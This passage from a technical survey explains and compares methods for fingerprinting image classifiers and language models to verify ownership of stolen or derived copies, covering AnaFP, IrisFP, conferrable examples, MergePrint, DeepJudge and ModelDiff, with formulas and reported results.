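so any $\tau$ between 1.3 and 2.0 will do. At the midpoint, 1.65, the new label leads by about 1.3 in the protected model, and an alteration can take away at most 0.6 of that. Every independent model still prefers the original label by at least 0.525.

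If heavier alterations can move the logits by $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the lower limit rises to 2.2 while the upper limit stays at 2.0. No distance satisfies both, and the owner has to discard the anchor. Multiplying both limits by $\|\delta\|$ gives the condition for an anchor to be usable:

$$\|\delta\| + \frac{2\varepsilon}{c} < \frac{m}{2L}$$

The left side is how far a query must be from the anchor to survive alteration, which is 0.65 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The right side, here 1.0, is the distance within which independent models are certain to keep the original label. The best anchors are therefore images that independent models label confidently but that lie close to the protected model's decision boundary.

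### How much the guarantee covers

The AnaFP paper states a theorem that any query within the two limits will identify every derived model and no independent one. But in practice, the owner has to estimate the quantities in those limits.

The rate $c$ is exact only at the boundary. If the new label's lead grows more slowly further from the boundary, a query needs to be further away than the formula gives. The proof also compares the new label only with the original one, although a third label could overtake both in an altered copy. An owner could deal with both problems by measuring the new label's margin over every other label at $x^*$ and requiring it to exceed $2\varepsilon$.

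The designers estimated the other three constants from two pools of surrogate models: six altered copies, made by fine-tuning and distillation, and six independent networks. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ therefore does not cover an alteration that moves the logits more than the alterations in those six copies did. They also measured $L$ only between the anchor and the boundary point, although the query lies beyond the boundary point.

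Even with such small pools, the designers found no valid fingerprints when they used cautious estimates, with $m$ below the margins of about 80 per cent of the independent surrogates and $L$ above the rates at which the logits of about 80 per cent change. They therefore relaxed both estimates, and for CIFAR-10 they used the medians, which gave 56 fingerprints. But half of the surrogates then have smaller margins than $m$, and half have logits that change faster than $L$, so the upper limit guarantees nothing for at least half of the models used to calculate it. Relaxing the estimates much further produced 1,158 fingerprints but lowered the AUC from 0.957 to 0.896.

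The lower limit on $\tau$ also depends on $\tau$ itself, because the limit is calculated from $\varepsilon$, the change in the logits at $x^*$, and $x^*$ moves with $\tau$. The owner therefore tries 500 evenly spaced values of $\tau$ up to the upper limit. For each one, they measure $\varepsilon$ again, recalculate the lower limit, and reject the value if it falls below that limit. From the rest, they choose the value furthest from whichever limit is nearer, which leaves room for errors in the estimates. This seems to help, since values of $\tau$ right next to either limit gave a slightly lower AUC.

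The formulas are thus a reasoned way to choose distances, but the case for AnaFP's reliability has to rest on experiments.

### AnaFP's results

AnaFP was tested on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a classifier for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and one for PROTEINS, a dataset that represents proteins as graphs. The test for each task used 120 derived and 120 independent models that had not been used to create the fingerprints. AnaFP had an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100, 0.963 on MNIST and 0.926 on PROTEINS.

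They compared it with six other methods. Besides *IPGuard*, these included UAP, which adds one noise pattern to many pictures, ADV-TRA, whose queries form a path across several boundaries, and AKH, the test by Godinot and colleagues that looks for repeated mistakes. The best of the six on each task scored 0.878, 0.850, 0.906 and 0.854. AnaFP's lead over *IPGuard* was wider, but it varied greatly with the alteration:

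| Alteration | AnaFP, CIFAR-10 | IPGuard, CIFAR-10 | AnaFP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.741 | 0.954 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.616 | 0.930 |
| Adding noise to the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.679 | 0.957 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.671 | 0.956 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.596 | 0.574 |

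The score for adversarial training is encouraging because the surrogate pool contained no adversarially trained copies. *IPGuard*'s weak score after fine-tuning is more surprising, since fine-tuned copies matched all of its queries in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning in the AnaFP experiments ran for 200 passes over the training data, which may have moved the boundary further.

AnaFP is clearly weak against distillation. It sets its lower limit from the largest change in the logits across the surrogate pool, which included distilled students, so the limit should have allowed for such models. Yet at a threshold that caught 80 per cent of new students on CIFAR-10, the test also flagged 22 per cent of independent models. If both limits had held, the two groups would not have overlapped. A student probably learns little about the exact position of the teacher's boundary from the teacher's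 answers on ordinary pictures.

AnaFP took 33 minutes to find fingerprints for a ResNet-18, not counting the time to train surrogates, while *IPGuard* took about one minute. AnaFP also works only on classifiers, so an owner cannot use it for a model that predicts a continuous quantity. None of the seven alterations was designed specifically against AnaFP, and an attacker who deliberately moves the decision boundary, as Yao and colleagues do, is a harder test.

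### Placing queries where many boundaries meet

In *IrisFP*, Geng and the same three colleagues try to avoid the conflict by changing where the query lies as well as its distance from the boundary. They place it near the point where the regions of all the classes meet. To do this, they adjust a picture until the protected model gives one class a moderately high probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With ten classes, the chosen class might have 30 per cent and each of the others just under 8. A query close to a single boundary might have 52 per cent for cat and 47 for dog. The first query has a much wider gap between its top two classes, although the model is less sure of its answer.

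Geng and colleagues argue that the wider gap makes the query more robust without pushing it deep into one class's region, where independent models would give the same answer. They also add four slightly different versions of each query, with randomly chosen target classes, because an independent model is unlikely to reproduce all five answers.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, *IrisFP* had an AUC of 0.927 against distillation, far above AnaFP's 0.596, but only 0.758 against adversarial training, where AnaFP had 0.930. These results come from two sets of experiments that differ too much to show which method suits which attack. For the same network design on CIFAR-10, ADV-TRA had an AUC against adversarial training of 0.742 in the AnaFP experiments and 0.025 in the *IrisFP* ones. An AUC of 0.025 means that nearly every independent model matched better than the derived ones. The adversarially trained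 copies in the *IrisFP* experiments had probably changed far more, so AnaFP's AUC of 0.983 in its own experiments does not show that its fingerprints survive adversarial training in general. *IrisFP* had an AUC of 0.929 on these more heavily changed copies, but it had also used adversarially trained surrogates to select its fingerprints. Its AUC against adversarial training was only 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

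### A margin for language models

A language model can reply to a question in countless ways, so it has no fixed classes with boundaries between them. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) create such classes by asking multiple-choice questions and accepting only A, B, C or D as an answer. The owner takes an exam question, picks a target answer $t$ to which the protected model assigns a low probability, and searches for a string of word fragments that makes the model switch to $t$ when placed before the question. The verifier sends the question with this prefix to a suspect model and counts a match if it also answers $t$.

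The equivalent of a logit margin here is based on log-odds. If a model answers $t$ with probability $q$, the log-odds are $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is zero at 50 per cent and positive above it. Let $O_0$ be the protected model's log-odds for the target on the plain question, and $O_u$ its log-odds with the prefix. The margin is

$$\Gamma = \min\{O_u,\; -O_0\},$$

so a large $\Gamma$ means that the target was unlikely before and is likely now. At $\Gamma = 3$, its probability was at most 4.7 per cent without the prefix and is at least 95.3 per cent with it.

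Wu and colleagues derive limits much like AnaFP's. Suppose that a derived model's log-odds with the prefix are at most $\varepsilon_D$ lower than the protected model's. Suppose also that an independent model's log-odds with the prefix are at most $\varepsilon_I$ higher than the protected model's on the plain question. If $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, then

$$\Pr(\text{derived model answers } t) \ge \sigma(\Gamma - \varepsilon_D), \qquad \Pr(\text{independent model answers } t) \le \sigma(-\Gamma + \varepsilon_I).$$

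The first limit exceeds the second whenever $2\Gamma > \varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_I$. For the small language model Qwen3-1.7B Base, the values that covered 90 per cent of cases were $\varepsilon_D \approx 2.97$ and $\varepsilon_I \approx 3.98$, so $\Gamma$ must be at least about 3.5. At $\Gamma = 4$, the formulas guarantee only that a derived model will give the target at least 74 per cent of the time and an independent one at most 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know $\varepsilon_D$ or $\varepsilon_I$ for an unfamiliar suspect, so this guarantee is conditional too.

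In the tests on Qwen3-1.7B Base, the gap between derived and independent models was widest at a moderate margin, although the formulas imply that a larger $\Gamma$ is always better. A prefix strong enough to produce a very large margin also starts to influence independent models, which increases $\varepsilon_I$. Wu and colleagues therefore stop the search as soon as $\Gamma$ reaches a set value. The trade-off is the same for images, but Wu and colleagues need only the protected model to build the fingerprint, and no surrogates.

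They tested the method on four protected models, with 20 queries for each. The average AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.913, 0.888 and 0.793 for three earlier black-box methods, ZeroPrint, ProFLingo and TRAP. The average matching rates, from a slightly different set of suspect models, are less impressive:

| Protected model | Its own matching rate | Derived models | Independent models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
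| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% | 1.000 |
| Llama3-8B | 65% | 45% | 29% | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 60% | 43% | 16% | 1.000 |

Even the protected Mistral model gave the expected answer to only 12 of its 20 queries. For Llama3-8B, the average derived model matched about nine and the average independent model about six, while random guessing would match five. Each test included only eight to eleven independent models, far too few to show that false accusations would be rare. More queries would help separate such close rates, but each one takes about 20 minutes of computing.

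The method held up well against several changes to the copy. Its AUC stayed above 0.91 when the host made word choice more random, and at 1.0 when Wu and colleagues merged Qwen3-1.7B Base with Qwen3-1.7B Instruct in various proportions. These are two versions of the same model, though, and merging with an unrelated one could dilute the fingerprint more.

They also distilled the Mistral model into a Llama-2-7B student, using 2,472 of its answers. The AUC for recognising the student rose from 0.31 before this training to 0.88 afterwards, higher than AnaFP achieved on distilled image classifiers. But they tested only one student, and it was trained on the same kind of multiple-choice question that the fingerprint uses, so a student trained on ordinary conversations might inherit much less of the fingerprint.

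In the harshest test, an attacker had obtained half of the secret queries and fine-tuned the copy to answer them normally. With enough training, the copy stopped giving the target answer to all of the leaked queries but still gave it to some of the others. When Wu and colleagues split each prefix into eight pieces and scattered them through the question, the copy still gave the target answer to at least 80 per cent of the unleaked queries.

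## Choosing test inputs that survive on simulated stolen copies

AnaFP uses its altered copies and independent models only to estimate how far a query should lie from the boundary. An owner can also use such models to select queries directly. The owner makes the copies that an attacker might make, gathers some independent models, and runs candidate queries on all of them. The owner then keeps the queries for which the copies, but not the independent models, give the same answer as the protected model.

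Testing queries on simulated stolen copies requires no theory of where decision boundaries lie, and it lets the owner check robustness and uniqueness on real networks before any theft. The owner can try any published alteration on their own model, and the attacker never sees the queries. But the method assumes that queries which work on a representative set of models will also work on models the owner has never seen, which Lukas and colleagues call a hypothesis. Sceptics can object that the method protects only against the alterations the owner thought of.

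### Conferrable adversarial examples

Adversarial examples often transfer: noise computed to fool one network also fools others. An example that fools independent networks is useless as a fingerprint query, so Lukas and colleagues looked for examples that transfer only to copies, which they call conferrable. They had reason to expect that some exist because a distilled student learns from the protected model's labels, including its mistakes, while an independent model learns from correct labels. The student may therefore pick up weaknesses specific to its teacher.

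Their protected model was a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained 18 students on its labels and 18 independent networks on the correct labels, all with the same design. For a picture $x$ and a label $t$, let $\text{Transfer}$ be the share of a set of models that give $x$ the label $t$. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the students and $\mathcal{R}$ for the independent networks, the conferrability score is

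$$\text{Confer}(x; t) = \text{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)\,\big(1 - \text{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x; t)\big).$$

If every student and half of the independent networks classify an altered cat image as "dog", the score is 0.5. It reaches 1 only if every student classifies the image as "dog" and no independent network does.

A share of models changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to follow. The search replaces it with average outputs. Let $\text{Surr}(x)$ be the students' average output and $\text{Ref}(x)$ the independent networks', with a random 30 per cent of the outputs dropped at each step. The search combines them class by class into

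$$M_E(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Surr}(x)\,(1 - \text{Ref}(x))\big),$$

which is high for a class that the students favour and the independent networks do not. Starting from an ordinary picture $x_0$, it adjusts the altered picture $x'$ to minimise

$$H\big(1, \max_t M_E(x')_t\big) - H\big(M(x_0), M(x')\big) + H\big(M(x'), \text{Surr}(x')\big),$$

where $M$ is the protected model and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as two outputs disagree. The first term raises the combined score of some class, the second pushes the protected model away from its original answer, and the third keeps the students in agreement with it. No pixel may change by more than a limit $\epsilon$. Whatever label the protected model ends up giving becomes the expected answer.

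The owner keeps only queries that score at least 0.95 on the 36 training models. With 18 models in each group, the score drops to 0.944 if one model disagrees with the rest of its group, so a query passes only if all the models within each group agree.

The scores were nearly perfect on the 36 networks used in the search, but averaged only 0.49 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ on five new students and five new independent networks. The students matched 85 per cent of the queries and the independent networks 42 per cent. At $\epsilon = 0.15$ the rates rose to 98 and 75 per cent, so larger changes made the queries more robust but much less unique. Lukas and colleagues suggest that a larger set of models would help.

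They also found out why networks that are not copies match so often. Many queries make a network mistake a cat for a dog or a car for a truck, which any network is prone to do. Networks trained on the same pictures also tend to share weaknesses. The threshold therefore has to be high, and at $\epsilon = 0.025$ a suspect model must match 75 per cent of the queries to count as a copy.

With that threshold, the fingerprint survived all four variants of fine-tuning. It also survived pruning of 70 and 80 per cent of the weights, and pruning 90 per cent reduced the copy's accuracy below the 85.55 per cent that an attacker needs. Three published extraction attacks failed to remove it, as did distillation into networks of other designs. The fingerprint distinguished new students from independent networks with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for *IPGuard*. *IPGuard*'s boundary inputs matched about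 18 per cent of the time on students and 16 per cent on independent networks.

Adversarial training did remove the fingerprint. A student trained on the protected model's labels, with adversarial examples added, matched only about 15 per cent of the queries at $\epsilon = 0.025$. Its accuracy was 89.75 per cent, slightly above the protected model's 89.30. The attacker doesn't need correct labels for this attack, but still has to do the computation to train a network from scratch.

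An attacker can also use transfer learning, taking a network already trained on other pictures and training it further on the protected model's labels. This removed the fingerprint when the attacker had the CIFAR-10 pictures, but not when they had only similar pictures from another dataset. The pre-trained network exceeded 80 per cent accuracy after one pass over the data, which may have been too little training for it to pick up the protected model's weaknesses. Correct labels also help the attacker, and the fingerprint survived only when the attacker had them for no more than half of the pictures.

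### Rehearsing pruning with random noise

An owner who worries mainly about pruning may not need to make any copies. The "characteristic examples" method in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) imitates pruned copies by adding random noise to the protected model's weights.

Each query starts as random pixels with a randomly chosen label $l$, so the owner needs no training pictures. At each of 500 steps, the search adds fresh noise $\Delta$, between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, to every weight $\theta$. It then moves the pixels in the direction that makes this disturbed network more confident of the label:

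$$x^{t+1} = \text{HighPass}\big\{\text{Clip}\big(x^t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{Loss}_{\theta+\Delta}(x^t, l))\big)\big\}$$

A query that gives the right answer under many random disturbances should also tolerate the disturbance that pruning causes.

The HighPass step is meant to improve uniqueness. It splits the picture into components ranging from coarse to fine patterns, deletes the coarsest, and reassembles the rest. Classifiers of all kinds rely heavily on coarse patterns, so a query built from them tends to fool independent networks too. For ImageNet pictures, the best setting deleted only about 0.4 per cent of the components.

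Wang and colleagues tested each step on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and used its close relative VGG-19 as the independent model. The matching rates, in per cent, show what each step contributes:

| Queries | VGG-19 (independent) | VGG-16, 40% pruned | VGG-16, 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 47 | 60 | 25 |
| Weight noise only | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Filter only | 16 | 69 | 29 |
| Both steps | 24 | 89 | 56 |

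Without the noise or the filter, the innocent VGG-19 matched more queries than the heavily pruned copy. Noise made the queries far more robust but also more likely to match VGG-19, and the filter more than offset that increase. These results use a noise level of $\delta = 0.001$. At $\delta = 0.007$, VGG-19 matched 98 per cent of the queries even with the filter.

One independent model is too few to estimate how often the test would mistake an independent model for a copy. A CIFAR-10 experiment used 20, all with the same design as the protected model. Under the setting that Wang and colleagues rate best, a copy with 95 per cent of its weights pruned matched 94 per cent of the queries, but the independent models matched 51 per cent on average. They judge settings by the difference between these two match rates, which does not account for how much the rate varies among independent models.

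### Searching for prompts on several language models

For language models, the same idea means searching for a prompt that draws a chosen reply from several related models at once. Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, present a method first released under the name RoFL. It starts with random word fragments and extends them with some of the protected model's least likely continuations. The reply $y$ that the model gives to this gibberish becomes the expected answer. The method then replaces fragments of the prompt $x$ one at a time, using a gradient-guided search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to maximise

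$$\sum_{M'} \sum_{h} \log p_{M'}(y \mid h, x).$$

The sums run over the protected model and its fine-tuned copies $M'$, and over several system prompts $h$. The owner therefore simulates changes to both the weights and the instructions around a query.

*SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method earlier called RAP-SM, uses nearly the same objective. Its search covers the protected model, one or more known derivatives, and several chat templates, the standard wrappers that hosts put around a user's message. The method places the optimised fragments in the cells of a small table so that they look less out of place. This matters because Nasery and colleagues blocked every RoFL query in one test by filtering out improbable text.

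Neither objective includes independent models, so the search doesn't discourage accidental matches, and the owner has to check for them afterwards. Tsai and colleagues found no accidental matches on five unrelated models. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested nine and found an average matching rate of 3.5 per cent with their most robust queries, up from 0.3 per cent without rehearsal. The highest rate was 8 per cent.

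### Rehearsing a merge

An owner can't collect every model that someone might merge with theirs. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, avoid the problem by simulating a merge with the public base model from which the owner's model was fine-tuned. If the base model has weights $\theta_b$ and the owner's model has weights $\theta_o$, the simulated merge is

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_b + \alpha(\theta_o - \theta_b).$$

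At $\alpha = 0.1$, only a tenth of the difference between the owner's model and the base remains. A fingerprint that is still detectable in a model this diluted should also survive a real merge in which the owner's model has a small share, as long as the other models do not actively interfere with it.

MergePrint embeds its fingerprint in two steps. The first searches for a prompt $x^*$ that already makes the reply $y$, usually a single word, fairly likely in a simulated merge with $\alpha = 0.3$:

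$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; \mathcal{L}\big(p_{\tilde{\theta}}(\cdot \mid x), y\big) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(p_{\theta_b}(\cdot \mid x), y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a model is from giving the reply. The second term discourages prompts that also work on the base model, and the search stops if a prompt begins to work there. The second step keeps the prompt fixed and tunes the owner's weights until the reply appears at $\alpha = 0.1$. This takes only 18 updates because the prompt already brings the model much closer to giving the reply. The scores of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, on ten benchmarks changed by an average of 0.15 points in either direction.

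Yamabe and colleagues measure how often a model gives the expected reply when they send the same query repeatedly. They merged the fingerprinted WizardMath-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat in different proportions. MergePrint's reply still appeared when the fingerprinted model's share was only 10 per cent, while the fingerprints of two earlier methods, TRAP and IF, had nearly vanished at 50 per cent. In a merge of three models, two of them carrying different fingerprints, each fingerprint appeared at least 93 per cent of the time, even when its model's share was 10 per cent. The MergePrint fingerprint also survived most merges of up to seven models in equal parts, but it disappeared from one seven-model merge made with TIES, a method that resolves conflicts between the models' weight changes.

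The choice of reply also affects whether a fingerprint survives. After an equal merge of two models, single-word replies always appeared, random ten-word sentences appeared 66 per cent of the time, and random strings of letters and digits never appeared. Replies that the model would hardly ever produce on its own are harder to embed.

### Alterations that the owner did not rehearse

Conferrable examples are evidence that rehearsal can also protect against alterations that were not rehearsed. Lukas and colleagues rehearsed only distillation, yet their fingerprint survived fine-tuning and heavy pruning. The language-model experiments show more clearly how far this protection extends.

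Queries are more likely to survive fine-tuning if the search for them also uses fine-tuned copies of the model, even copies trained on different data. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets in succession, none of which they had used in their search. Queries found on the protected model alone succeeded 88, then 75, then 62.5 per cent of the time, while queries found using one or two other fine-tuned copies as well succeeded every time. On nine publicly released derivatives of the same model, queries found on the protected model alone succeeded 18 per cent of the time on average. Those found using fine-tuned copies averaged 60 per cent, with a low of 20 per cent on the medical model Meditron.

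Tsai and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why fine-tuning should leave such queries alone. Ordinary training text hardly ever resembles random fragments, and they argue that its effects on the reply to a strange prompt mostly cancel out. They prove that after one training step on $n$ examples, the log-probability of the expected reply changes, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, by no more than about

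$$\eta L^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the largest possible gradient and $\rho$ is the share of training prompts that are equally strange. But the proof assumes the cancellation, which is the main thing in doubt, and real fine-tuning takes many steps. The decline of the unrehearsed queries to 62.5 per cent suggests that the effects do add up.

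Rehearsing a single specialised copy can be very narrow. When Wang, Xu and colleagues added a finance model to the search, their queries succeeded 94 per cent of the time on that model but only 4 per cent on CodeLlama, a programming model with the same ancestor. Adding a heavily pruned copy and two chat templates worked much better across the board:

| Model tested | Search on Llama-2-7B alone | With a pruned copy and two templates |
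|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | 78% | 98% |
| Vicuna (conversation) | 14% | 56% |
| Chinese-language model | 8% | 60% |
| Model tuned on human preferences (DPO) | 34% | 82% |
| Merge with WizardMath (DELLA method) | 18% | 54% |
| Finance model | 2% | 16% |
| CodeLlama | 0% | 12% |
| Llemma (mathematics) | 2% | 4% |
| 10% pruned by estimated importance (Taylor) | 4% | 14% |

The improvements are large, but the last four rates are hard to distinguish from the 8 per cent that one unrelated model reached. Part of the gain also comes from the new queries working better on Llama-2-7B itself. The researchers chose this combination after comparing many on the same test models, so an owner should expect somewhat worse results.

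Their later tests on other model families are more convincing for that reason. For Qwen2.5-14B, they chose test inputs using a pruned copy and two templates, then tested three derivatives that had not been used in the search. Success rose from 28 to 78 per cent on the instruction-following version, from 18 to 62 on the programming version, and from 22 to 68 on the mathematics version.

MergePrint's fingerprints can also survive changes other than merging. Yamabe and colleagues fine-tuned a fingerprinted model on 52,000 instructions, and it still gave the expected reply every time, compared with 34 per cent of the time for IF and never for TRAP. Storing the weights in eight bits made no difference. The reply survived when they removed up to half the weights, smallest first, but never appeared at 60 per cent. Removing weights at random eliminated it at a lower percentage. These results are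 for one embedded behaviour, which the owner had made strong enough to survive merging, so they don't show that a prompt found in an unchanged model would last as well.

No combination of rehearsed alterations worked against some changes. For example, when Wang, Xu and colleagues pruned whole components with the smallest weights, success was close to zero whatever they had rehearsed. Rehearsing on one specific compressed model gave 90 per cent success on that model and almost none on other compressed ones. Some of these copies may have been too damaged to be worth stealing, but that was not true of the adversarially trained students that Lukas and colleagues failed to detect.

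Rehearsal often protects against alterations that the owner left out, but nobody can yet predict which ones. The similarity of two models' weights is a poor guide. WizardMath's weights are almost identical to Llama-2-7B's, yet adding it to the search gave average success below 10 per cent on the fine-tuned models, while adding a pruned copy with much less similar weights gave about 22 per cent. Rehearsing an alteration does not guarantee protection against it either. Lukas and colleagues proposed adding adversarial training to the rehearsal, and Geng and colleagues later did so for *IrisFP*, which still did little better than chance against adversarial training on Tiny-ImageNet.

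### The cost of rehearsal

Generating conferrable examples takes a lot of computation because the owner has to train 36 networks. Lukas and colleagues call this a one-time effort but concede that it may be impractical where training even one model costs too much. Owners who compare several designs before choosing one may already have some of the networks they need. Training 18 independent versions of a large language model isn't feasible.

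Methods for language models therefore choose test inputs using fine-tuned copies or derivatives that others have published, so the search itself takes most of the computation. The *SRAF* search runs for up to 1,000 steps and tries 512 replacements at each. With two models and two templates, finding a single query can take about two million trials, four times as many as with one model and one template. Tsai and colleagues also repeat their search 20 times to discard fragile prompts.

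Simulating the alteration takes much less computation. Characteristic examples need only the protected model and random noise. MergePrint also needs the base model, and takes less than two minutes to find a prompt and about seven to tune the weights. This speed depends on having a formula that imitates the alteration. Weight averaging is easy to imitate, but distillation is not. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that a student model would be very unlikely to inherit the MergePrint fingerprint, because ordinary questions never bring out the secret reply.

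## Comparing patterns of behaviour instead of single answers

A matching rate counts every query as a hit or a miss, so a tiny change in a model can turn a match into a miss. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the doubtful cat's scores from 6.0 for cat and 5.8 for dog to 5.8 for cat and 5.9 for dog. The answer flips to "dog" and the match is lost, although the scores have barely changed. A test that compared the scores themselves, or how they vary over many pictures, would still show a close resemblance.

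Comparing patterns of behaviour is useful because an alteration can change many individual answers but leave most of the relations among them intact, such as which inputs the network treats as similar and which ones make its output unstable. An attacker who wants a useful copy also has reason to preserve those relations. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a dilemma for the attacker, because a better copy also resembles the original more closely. But good models also resemble one another. Any competent classifier treats cats as more like dogs than like ships, so the designer needs a pattern that copies inherit but that doesn't appear in independent models.

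### Comparing outputs, neurons and layers

DeepJudge, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, measures up to six distances between the protected model $f$ and a suspect model $\hat f$, then takes a vote. Two of the distances need only black-box access. Robustness distance uses a set $T$ of adversarial examples made against the protected model and compares the share that each model labels correctly:

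$$\text{RobD} = \big|\text{Rob}(\hat f, T) - \text{Rob}(f, T)\big|$$

The protected model gets nearly all of them wrong. A copy should too, though it need not give the same wrong labels, while an independent model usually resists. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares the probabilities $p(x)$ and $\hat p(x)$ that the two models output:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \Big[K\big(p(x), q(x)\big) + K\big(\hat p(x), q(x)\big)\Big], \qquad q = \frac{p + \hat p}{2},$$

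where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The other four distances need white-box access. Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the output of neuron $i$ in some layer, $h(x)$ the outputs of the whole layer, and $S$ a function that returns 1 if a neuron's output exceeds a set level and 0 otherwise. The neuron distances and the layer output distance are

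$$\text{NOD}_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x}\big|\phi_i(x) - \hat\phi_i(x)\big|, \qquad \text{NAD}_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x}\big|S(\phi_i(x)) - S(\hat\phi_i(x))\big|,$$

$$\text{LOD} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x}\big\|h(x) - \hat h(x)\big\|_2.$$

The last distance, LAD, averages NAD over all neurons in a layer. For these tests, the owner makes one input per neuron by adjusting an ordinary picture until that neuron's response is unusually strong compared with its responses to the training data. A copy should show the same extreme responses.

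Each distance counts as a vote for "copy" if it falls below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues calculate from independent models of the same design. Their CIFAR-10 results show how the distances behave:

| Suspect model | RobD | JSD | LOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Last layer reset, then all layers trained | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 60% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.23 | 2.80 |
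| Adversarially trained copy | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| Student trained on the protected model's probabilities | 0.72 | 0.44 | – |
| Independent model | 0.92 | 0.60 | 11.85 |
| Threshold | 0.82 | 0.54 | 6.89 |

Fine-tuning and pruning left every distance well below its threshold. In the same experiments, *IPGuard*'s matching rate fell sharply when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers or pruned even 20 per cent of the weights, which supports comparing behaviour in aggregate. The student model in the table was closer to the threshold. Two weaker students, one for CIFAR-10 and one for spoken words, had about half the protected model's accuracy and went undetected.

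Adversarial training stopped both black-box distances from detecting the copy, but it lowered the copy's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues restored detection by generating the adversarial examples from pictures that were difficult for the protected model. This change was hardly necessary for the white-box distances.

Fine-tuning with more data or a higher learning rate raised the black-box distances considerably but changed the white-box neuron distances little. Heavier pruning increased all the distances. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing early layers, which respond to simple visual features that fine-tuning tends to preserve. When they retrained copies of a CIFAR-10 model to recognise house numbers, the outputs could no longer be compared with the original's, but white-box distances from early layers still identified every copy.

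However, these distances compare each neuron with the neuron in the same position in the other model, so the compared layers must have the same design. Permuting the parameters would presumably defeat the comparison, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

A black-box test can handle a copy with a new task if it never compares the two models' outputs directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, compare each output only with other outputs of the same model. They take ordinary inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and make an adversarial partner $x_i'$ for each. The model's decision distance vector records how far its output moves within each pair:

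$$\text{DDV}_f = \big(d(f(x_1), f(x_1')),\; \dots,\; d(f(x_n), f(x_n'))\big)$$

For classifiers, $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two outputs. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\text{DDV}_f \cdot \text{DDV}_g}{\|\text{DDV}_f\|\,\|\text{DDV}_g\|}$$

Take a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and three inputs with their partners. The protected model gives the first picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its partner 0.2 and 0.8. The first distance is therefore

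$$1 - \frac{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{0.82}\,\sqrt{0.68}} \approx 0.65.$$

Suppose the other two distances are 0.40 and 0.10. A fine-tuned copy gives the first picture the same probabilities but its partner 0.55 and 0.45. The copy no longer mistakes the partner for a dog, so a test that matched labels would record a miss. Its first distance is only 0.16, and suppose the others have shrunk to 0.12 and 0.02. The similarity is still

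$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.16 + 0.40 \times 0.12 + 0.10 \times 0.02}{0.770 \times 0.201} \approx 0.995,$$

because the copy reacts less strongly to every pair but in much the same proportions. An independent model with distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 scores about 0.35.

The method relies on the proportions between those distances staying the same, and ignores the distances' overall size. But no distance can be negative, so unrelated models can score highly too. A model with a distance of 0.2 on every pair would have a similarity of 0.86 in this example. Li and colleagues therefore choose partners that produce varied outputs, and set the threshold at the highest score among models known to be unrelated. When they stopped selecting for variety, accuracy fell by a quarter.

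ModelDiff was tested on 144 pairs of related image classifiers. A result counted as correct if the related pair scored higher than each of 71 unrelated pairs. ModelDiff was correct for every pair made by fine-tuning for a new task, pruning up to 80 per cent of the weights, quantisation, or distillation that also used the teacher's internal features. It failed on all 12 students that had a different architecture from the teacher and had learned only from the teacher's outputs, so its overall accuracy was 91.7 per cent. It can compare models with different architectures and classes, but they must accept inputs of the same shape. The score is symmetrical, so it cannot show which of the two models came first.

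ZEST, which Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022) present in *A Zest of LIME*, compares the reasons behind the answers. Two classifiers may both recognise a cat, one mainly from the ears and the other from the sofa behind it. LIME, an existing technique for explaining predictions, reveals such differences by fitting a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input. Around reference input $x_i$, this approximates the network as

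$$f(z) \approx w_i^f \cdot z + b_i^f,$$

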